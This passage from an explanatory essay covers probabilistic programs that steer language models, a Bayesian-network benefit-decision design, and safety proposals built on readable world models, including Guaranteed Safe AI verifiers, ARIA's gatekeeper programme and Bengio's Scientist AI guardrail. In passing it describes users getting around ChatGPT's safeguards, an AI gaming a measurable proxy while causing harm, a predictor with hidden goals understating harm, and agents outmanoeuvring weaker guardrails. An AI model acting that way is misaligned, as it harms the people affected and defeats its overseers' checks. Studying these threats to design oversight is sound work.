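The second way to combine the two technologies is to use the language model as a component of the probabilistic program. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A PPL can handle each draw like any other random choice, so a program can `sample` from the language model and condition on a rule that the text must follow.

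Lew and colleagues (2023) call their method SMC steering, and Staton includes one of their examples in his slides. The language model has to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. In slightly simplified form, the program is:

```
text = ""
while true:
    token = sample(llm("The Fed says" + text))
    if token == end_of_text: break
    text = text + token
    observe(longest_word(text) <= 5, true)
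```

The simplest way to enforce such a rule is masking, in which the software blocks any token that would immediately break the rule and the language model chooses among the rest. In the example, masking produced continuations that broke off at "mortg" and "infl". The software allowed these fragments because they have no more than five letters, and by the time it blocked the rest of "mortgage" or "inflation", the model could no longer choose another word.

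For example, suppose the language model starts with "infl" 80% of the time and "it" 20% of the time. After "infl", the model puts only 1% of its probability on tokens the rule allows, compared with 50% after "it".

| First token | Language model's probability | Probability of obeying the rule next | Share with masking | Share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infl | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80% | 7% |
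| it | 0.2 | 0.50 | 20% | 93% |

Masking does not use the third column. It forces every text that starts with "infl" to continue in one of the few permitted ways, however unnatural. Conditioning multiplies the second and third columns, which gives 0.008 and 0.1, and divides each product by their sum.

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates this with many candidate texts. Of 1,000 candidates, about 800 start with "infl" and the rest with "it". At the next token, each "infl" candidate gets a weight of 0.01 and each "it" candidate gets 0.5. The engine then copies candidates in proportion to their weights, so about 74 of the new 1,000 start with "infl" and 926 with "it". In the original example, the steered continuation begins with the Fed buying $100B in debt per month, in short words and natural English.

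Each candidate requires its own run of the language model, but using too few makes the results unreliable. With only five candidates, all of them would start with "infl" a third of the time, and reweighting could not correct this.

Lew and colleagues also compare their method with beam search, which looks for the single most probable text. Beam search favours short texts because each additional token lowers the probability, and in the example a thorough search returned just "no". Sampling from the posterior avoids this. The same kind of program can fill in blanks in the middle of a sentence, or combine two prompts by keeping only tokens that suit both. Combining prompts that asked for a favourite physicist and a favourite writer produced Richard Feynman.

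Two papers from 2025 extend the approach. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* applies it to rules about the form and meaning of the text. *Self-Steering Language Models* has a language model write the steering program, so the first way of combining the technologies produces the code used in the second. A reviewer has to read that code too.

An inspector of a steered system can read the rule and confirm that the text obeys it, but the rule must be something software can test, such as word length or valid code. The probabilities still come from the language model, and nobody can see why it assigns them. The sentence about the Fed's $100B follows the rule, but the program does not check whether the Fed said it.

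### A Bayesian network between the language model and the decision

Steering leaves the content of an answer to the language model. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) proposes taking the decision away from the model. In his Glassbox Framework, people with the appropriate authority write a Bayesian network for one kind of decision. A language model reads the documents in a case and proposes a value for each variable in the network. The network then computes the probability of each outcome, and a language model puts the result into words. If the proposed values are unlikely in combination, the network sends a specific question back to the language model before continuing.

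His example is an application for a state benefit. The language model is confident that the applicant is unemployed, but finds unclear signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict, and the language model looks again at the bank statements and employer references and concludes that there is no income. The trace ends with these probabilities:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | 0.91 |
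| No regular income | 0.83 |
| Resident | 0.97 |
| Enough contributions | 0.88 |
| Eligible for the benefit | 0.87 |

The applicant can challenge one row, for instance by using payslips to prove the contributions. This makes the rows more useful than a summary of which words influenced a language model.

A reader can also use the trace to find a problem with the example. If the law requires all four conditions, the probability of meeting them all can't be higher than that of the least certain one, 0.83. If the four were independent, it would be only 0.64. So either the 0.87 is wrong, or the network allows some applicants to qualify without meeting every condition, in which case the applicant needs to see that rule. Leonelli doesn't give the probabilities that connect the conditions to the outcome. The case is hypothetical, and he makes clear that he has not built the system. He argues for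 a design and reports no tests of it.

Its most practical suggestion is to treat a language model's reading of a note as uncertain evidence with a likelihood ratio, like the alarm. Suppose a language model reads a technician's note that a pump "sounds rough" and reports a faulty bearing with 95% confidence. Setting `fault` to true would make the rest of the pump program pointless. If the language model reports a fault five times as often for faulty bearings as for sound ones, the report raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 9%. Converting the 95% into odds of 19 to 1 and using that as the ratio would raise it to 28%. Leonelli considers deriving such ratios from a language model's own probabilities an open problem. An owner with enough old notes could estimate them directly by comparing the language model's reports with what mechanics found inside the pumps.

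The step that sends questions back can also flag correct answers, because it responds to combinations to which the network assigns a low probability. An applicant who really is unemployed but has a small regular income would trigger the flag, and a second or third reading might remove the conflict from the record without resolving it. The trace should therefore keep every answer, as the example trace does.

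Leonelli acknowledges that the translation from language into variables is the weakest point. A language model could systematically miss phrases that indicate a legal condition, and the network's structure would not reveal the omissions. He also warns that a badly specified network would produce wrong decisions with orderly records, and that officials might give these decisions more weight than a bare answer from a language model.

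His design does leave less code to review, since people write one network and use it for every case, and the language model can't add variables or leave them out. It suits benefits particularly well because the law already lists the conditions. He dismisses the option of doing without language models because institutions already depend on them. But for a benefit with four conditions, the office could do without one by putting four questions on a form.

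## Proposals for general-purpose AI with readable world models

Leonelli's network handles a single kind of decision, but users may ask a general-purpose AI system for almost anything. Some researchers still want such systems to depend on a readable world model, a description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. Stuart Russell wants the AI itself to reason with this model, while the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal uses it to check an AI that may be unreadable. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would learn a probability distribution over many such models.

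### Russell's project

Russell, who helped develop BLOG and NET-VISA, received a fellowship in 2022 from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* describes a plan to combine PPLs with a theory of how to build agents from components and with formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended). The plan starts from the idea that general-purpose AI has to know things and reason with what it knows. For example, an AI system could invent a gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO only if it knew physics, and it could not have learned physics from billions of examples of such detectors.

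In a 2023 interview in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell calls the goal "well-founded, interpretable, and provably safe" AI. By "well-founded" he means that people can understand rigorously how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. This is a demanding standard. In the pump program, for example, people can read what the system knows in the code and what it wants on the cost lines. But to learn what it will do, they have to run the inference engine, and for a large program the answer would be an approximation.

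The project's page lists five papers from 2023 and 2024, though the list may be incomplete. Probabilistic programs are mentioned in only one title, that of the paper on SMCP3, the method that lets users write SMC proposals as programs. The other four papers cover look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network, a way to generate programs by diffusion (the technique behind many image generators), the minimum that agents need to know to coordinate, and the theory of reinforcement learning. None of the five presents a general-purpose system or a proof that one would be safe.

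### A forecast of a return to explicit models

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell predicted that AI would probably turn away from end-to-end deep learning within ten years. Systems would again consist of separate parts with well-defined meanings, based on logic and probability, and deep learning would connect them to raw data such as camera images. He gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an existing example. He stressed that people need not write such representations by hand, since science is a well-defined body of knowledge that people learned from data.

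He acknowledged that many of his colleagues disagreed, and offered six reasons:

| Russell's reason | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning generalises poorly, picks up spurious patterns and needs far more data than people do | Much weaker on generalisation, though the need for data remains |
| These problems may help to sink flagship projects such as self-driving cars | Large language models, the new flagship, have kept improving |
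| People can analyse an explicit system in terms of what it knows and how it reasons, which makes it more rigorous, transparent and modular | As strong as before |
| Circuits, including neural networks, express general knowledge badly | Partly avoided, because language models can write programs |
| A system needs prior knowledge to learn from few examples | Still true, but networks seem to absorb much of it from text |
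| Supplying knowledge can improve a system more easily than supplying data | Partly met, because users can put knowledge in a prompt, though the system may not use it correctly |

As for the fourth reason, a program can use one loop to state a rule about every pump in a plant, whereas a fixed circuit needs separate parts for each pump.

Russell wrote that language systems had a brittle and often parrot-like understanding of language, and that it was overly optimistic to expect that more data or computing power would be enough. Later evidence counts against that judgment. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, cites a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

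The forecast still has until 2032 to come true, and explicit programs do play a growing part. He expected explicit models to do the reasoning and neural networks to supply their data, but those roles are now nearly reversed, with language models doing much of the reasoning and writing explicit programs as a product or a tool. His argument from transparency still holds, but mainly as a reason to want readable systems. It makes them more likely only if buyers or governments insist on them.

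### Checking an AI that nobody can read

Russell and Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) with 15 others. It calls for three components around an AI system, which does not itself need to be readable. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to.

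Suppose that a neural network controls the pump and that nobody understands its weights. The pump program can serve as the world model. The owner's specification is that, in at most 1% of cases, the network may leave a faulty pump running. The network has only four possible inputs, so the verifier can try them all. If it finds that the network stops the pump only when both signals are on, the probability of leaving a faulty pump running is

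0.02 × (1 − 0.649) = 0.007

and the network passes. Anyone can check this result without knowing how the network reaches its decisions. People have to be able to read and dispute the world model, the specification and the proof, but not the AI.

Suppose the owner adds a second rule, that the network may stop at most 1% of sound pumps. In the original program, a sound pump shows both signals with probability 0.5%, so the network passes again. But on the real pumps, where hot days cause both signals, the figure is 2.2%, so the network breaks the rule even though the proof is valid. The first guarantee still holds even though the program leaves out heat, because heat doesn't affect the signals from a faulty pump. So an inspector can't judge whether a world model is good enough without knowing which specification it has to support.

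Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testing can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A long record of safe operation is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The paper suggests that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of such a record. Human drivers may also start to behave differently around the car. The paper draws a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

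Writing the specifications can also be difficult. A rule about stopping pumps is easy to write, but "never give harmful advice" would require a definition of harm and a model of what people do with the advice. An AI that optimises for a measurable substitute may satisfy the substitute while causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also consider specifications that use neural networks to recognise concepts such as harm, but these networks would make part of the specification unreadable to the people who are supposed to check it.

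### Six levels of world model

The paper ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if someone succeeded in building it. The last column gives examples of the ranking applied to the pump.

| Level | World model | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with all assumptions implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past readings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts what the pump will do |
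| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made | Software that proposes many pump programs and gives the engineers' own program a reasonable share of the probability |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | The pump program, after engineers have checked every line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A pump model derived from the mechanics of bearings and heat |
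| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that the controller never outputs "run" when it receives both signals |

The last level is more modest than it sounds. Without a world model, one can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, such as which readings lead to which command. Such a proof can't show whether a fault destroys the pump, because that depends on the world.

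Dalrymple and colleagues place probabilistic programs written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The sports programs from the 2025 experiments would be at Level 2 at best, since nobody audited them before the system used them. They expect such programs to be "interpretable by default" if the language model learned from human-written code. This seems optimistic, because people can easily misread code even when it resembles human code. The function named `inexperienced_canoe_racer`, for example, tested for weakness and low effort instead of experience.

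The paper puts hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, but most of them would belong at Level 3 by its own definitions, because an engineer who writes and checks a model has not derived it from physics. One system can also combine levels, with a proof for its electronics and a much rougher model of the people around it.

### How long a guarantee lasts

A proof about a world model says something about the world only while the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it will meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least

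(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of error is 0.001 per step, the guaranteed probability of avoiding error is 0.999 after one step and about 0.37 after 1,000. An AI that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. Keeping the guarantee at 99% for that long would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step, and keeping it there for a year would require about 3 in 10 billion.

The 0.37 is a minimum, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. It also depends on the chance of an error at the next step staying at or below 0.001 for as long as the model has been right. If we know only that each step has a 0.001 chance of error overall, the probability of no error in 1,000 steps can be anything from 0, if every run has exactly one error, to 0.999, if all the errors occur together in one run out of a thousand. Omitted causes tend to produce clusters of errors, as when a model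 without weather is wrong for the whole of a hot week.

The proof can't provide ε either. Someone has to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with reality, so even a system with a formal guarantee needs the predictive checks that statisticians use, and is exposed to the errors those checks miss.

### Whether the model can be large enough

Some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone could build a readable model good enough to check a very capable AI, even with a lot of help from other AI systems. Suppose an AI writes software and the specification forbids hidden security holes. If the world model can't distinguish safe code from code with a hole that nobody has discovered, the verifier has to approve both or reject both. Making the model more cautious doesn't help, because the verifier then rejects all code. A model that could distinguish them would need to contain about as much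 knowledge of software as the AI has. These researchers also doubt that a verifier could prove much about such a model, since proving what a program predicts is usually harder than running it, and a detailed model may be too slow even to run.

Defenders of the approach answer that the model has to predict only what the specification mentions. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. A good model of the human body could show that a new drug is toxic even if the AI that designed the drug knows much more about chemistry. This reply is strong for narrow rules but weaker for rules such as "do no harm", because almost anything in the world can affect whether an action harms someone.

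Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the more basic worry that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a guarantee would become weaker where knowledge is lacking. They add that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could plan reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But such an AI's model might consist of billions of unreadable weights, so this argument doesn't show that a readable one exists.

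They also reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. That is true, and the pump program has the same advantage over a classifier. However, an engineer who needs a proof has to write down every relevant assumption, whereas a developer can test and release a product without stating them precisely. If writing them down takes decades, developers will use vaguer methods instead.

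### Modelling people by what they might do

People are the hardest part of most environments to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would itself be a general-purpose AI. They propose giving up accuracy to keep the model readable. The world model lists a set of possible behaviours instead of assigning a probability to each one, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. Azzolini and colleagues' decision programs, which leave some probabilities open, use a similar idea.

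Suppose the pump's operators sometimes override the network and restart the pump. Nobody knows how often, so the model allows an override at any time. In the worst case, the operator always overrides the network, and a faulty pump keeps running with probability 0.02. The network would then fail the 1% rule, which it had passed at 0.007. The owner could install a lock that prevents a restart while both signals are on, or could assume that no operator would restart the pump then. Either change restores the proof, but only the lock makes the pump safer. An inspector should therefore check whether the model's limits on people's behaviour are enforced or only assumed.

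The method works best when a physical barrier or a strict procedure limits what people can do. It is much harder to apply to a system that gives advice to millions of people. If the set of human reactions covers every possibility, it includes a dangerous reaction to any given answer, so no answer passes. Excluding those reactions means the guarantee doesn't cover people who react that way.

### A funding programme changes course

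The largest practical test of these ideas was supposed to come from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA (2024) launched the Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple, the paper's joint first author, to build a "gatekeeper" using advanced AI. The gatekeeper would let other AI systems act only within agreed limits on tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027.

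The original plan had three strands. Mathematicians and software engineers would build languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to train AI systems that could use the tools. Other teams would apply the results to electricity, telecommunications and clinical trials.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, and that he now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon provide most of the abilities he had planned to fund. He told colleagues that the selection would probably end without a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it at once, and the £18 million went to the tools.

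In 2026 ARIA cancelled the programme's next round of applications to physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. The demonstration made sense only if developers might hold back powerful systems with dangerous uses, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved that hypothesis. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Her May 2026 plan also gives a political reason for the change. The programme had hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper, and Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before.

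The change means that the programme will produce less evidence about the hardest world models, though none of these reasons is that world models failed. In its *Safeguarded AI* funding call, ARIA now asks for security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack the software. Software suits this method because people designed the environment it runs in. The rules of a programming language are already written down, so the world model for a firewall is much closer to complete than a model of a power grid or a hospital. As a precedent, Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks, including on a manned helicopter.

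Probabilistic programs are a small part of the theory strand of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme. It lists 22 theory projects, including one at the University of Kent with probabilistic programs in its title and several others on the mathematics of random processes. Ammann plans to find a common mathematical language for combining many kinds of model, including those with and without known probabilities. She compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, which later became the basis for the database language SQL.

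Under her plan, AI agents would write most of the models and proofs, and a small, trusted program would check the proofs. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because no proof can check those, and tools would help them find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. While a system runs, a monitor would compare new observations with the world model. It could catch the pump program's omission by reporting that both signals occur together more often than the model predicts. For scientific models of the climate or the economy, she suggests checking consistency instead of correctness, since their causal structure is uncertain. That limit is sensible, but a consistent model can still omit a relevant factor such as the weather.

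### Scientist AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking an AI that acts, but Bengio, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, would prefer to build one that only predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes his design for a Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the available observations and assigns each theory a probability. A neural network, called the inference machine, answers questions by combining what the theories imply. Both the theories and the questions consist of statements in ordinary or formal language.

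The design would therefore apply the Bayesian treatment of competing pump programs to knowledge in general. A person could read the theories behind an answer and ask for the reasons for each step. Because the system would keep several theories instead of committing to one, it should report uncertainty where they conflict.

A language model estimates how likely people are to write "AI will never surpass humans", whereas Scientist AI would take the sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it and treat its truth as a latent variable, since the writer might be right, mistaken or lying. Working with statements also separates the probability of an event from the probability of a phrase. A language model divides its probability between "the bearing is faulty" and "the bearing has a defect", even though both describe the same event.

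In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). A year later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) described a more detailed version in which the neural network has a larger role. The network, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. It can answer directly or with help from an Explainer, which proposes other statements that may bear on the question. The Predictor then estimates how probable those statements are and averages over them.

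Suppose that someone asks whether the operator's pump has a fault, given both signals, and the Explainer proposes the statement "today is hot". An accurate Predictor would give this a probability of 0.65. It would put the probability of a fault at 0.057 if the day is hot and 0.957 if it isn't:

0.65 × 0.057 + 0.35 × 0.957 = 0.37

The system can show these steps along with the answer, which is useful because an operator who sees them will look outside. But a reader can check only the arithmetic. The 0.65 comes from a neural network, and no line of code specifies how often hot days occur or how they affect the alarm. If the Predictor answers directly, there are no steps to show. Readable theories were central to the 2025 design but are an optional aid in the 2026 version.

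The argument for safety therefore depends more on how the Predictor is trained than on people reading its world model. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor to match the posterior for a fixed dataset, and would never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. A system rewarded for the effects of its answers might learn to choose answers that bring about those effects. Without such rewards, they argue, a dangerous Predictor could arise only by accident. It would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few possible Predictors do that. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce one.

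People can still build an agent with a Predictor by asking it what an agent would do and then acting on the answer. The design therefore includes a guardrail that compares two predicted probabilities of harm, one if the system answers and one if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by more than a threshold. Anyone who inspects the threshold needs to know that, on this scale, raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about the same as raising it from 11% to 20%, although the second increase is about 90 times as large in absolute terms.

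The proof covers hidden goals inside the Predictor, but not misuse or unintended errors. If the data contain nothing about a hazard, even the correct posterior will miss it, and the guardrail will approve the answer. Errors with a common cause can also occur together, as the pump program's do on hot days. The software that separates what people said from what is true exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero is still building the rest. In July, it announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

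Critics question whether the Bayesian part adds much. Disagreement among a few ordinary networks, trained separately, can also reveal uncertainty, and a posterior over networks may contain the same false patterns as the networks themselves. These critics think the difficult and valuable step is finding readable theories that predict as well as a large network. The usual defence is that a single network tends to be confidently wrong in new situations because it does not keep track of the alternatives. A full posterior solves this in principle, but Izmailov and colleagues' networks did not have this benefit on distorted images. Priors over readable theories might do better than their priors over unnamed weights, but no one has shown this at a comparable scale.

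The 2025 paper also requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, since a more capable agent could find actions whose harm the guardrail fails to predict. If only large neural networks are that capable, the guardrail will be one too, and people will have to trust its probabilities for the same kinds of reasons that they trust other networks. The main difference will be a better training method.

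### Partners in thought

A less ambitious proposal keeps a person in charge of the reasoning. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Katherine Collins and colleagues (2024) argue for AI systems that act as "thought partners". These systems would maintain explicit models of the problem and of the person they work with, and probabilistic programs are one natural way to write those models. The aim is for the person to be able to follow the system's reasoning, and for the system to be able to work out what the person believes and wants.

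In the pump example, an AI partner might notice that the technician and the manager want to stop the machine for different reasons, and show each of them the number they disagree with. To do this it would need a model of the two people, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider the hardest part. But the model could be rough, because the technician can correct a wrong guess about his beliefs as soon as he sees it, which people affected by automated decisions can rarely do.
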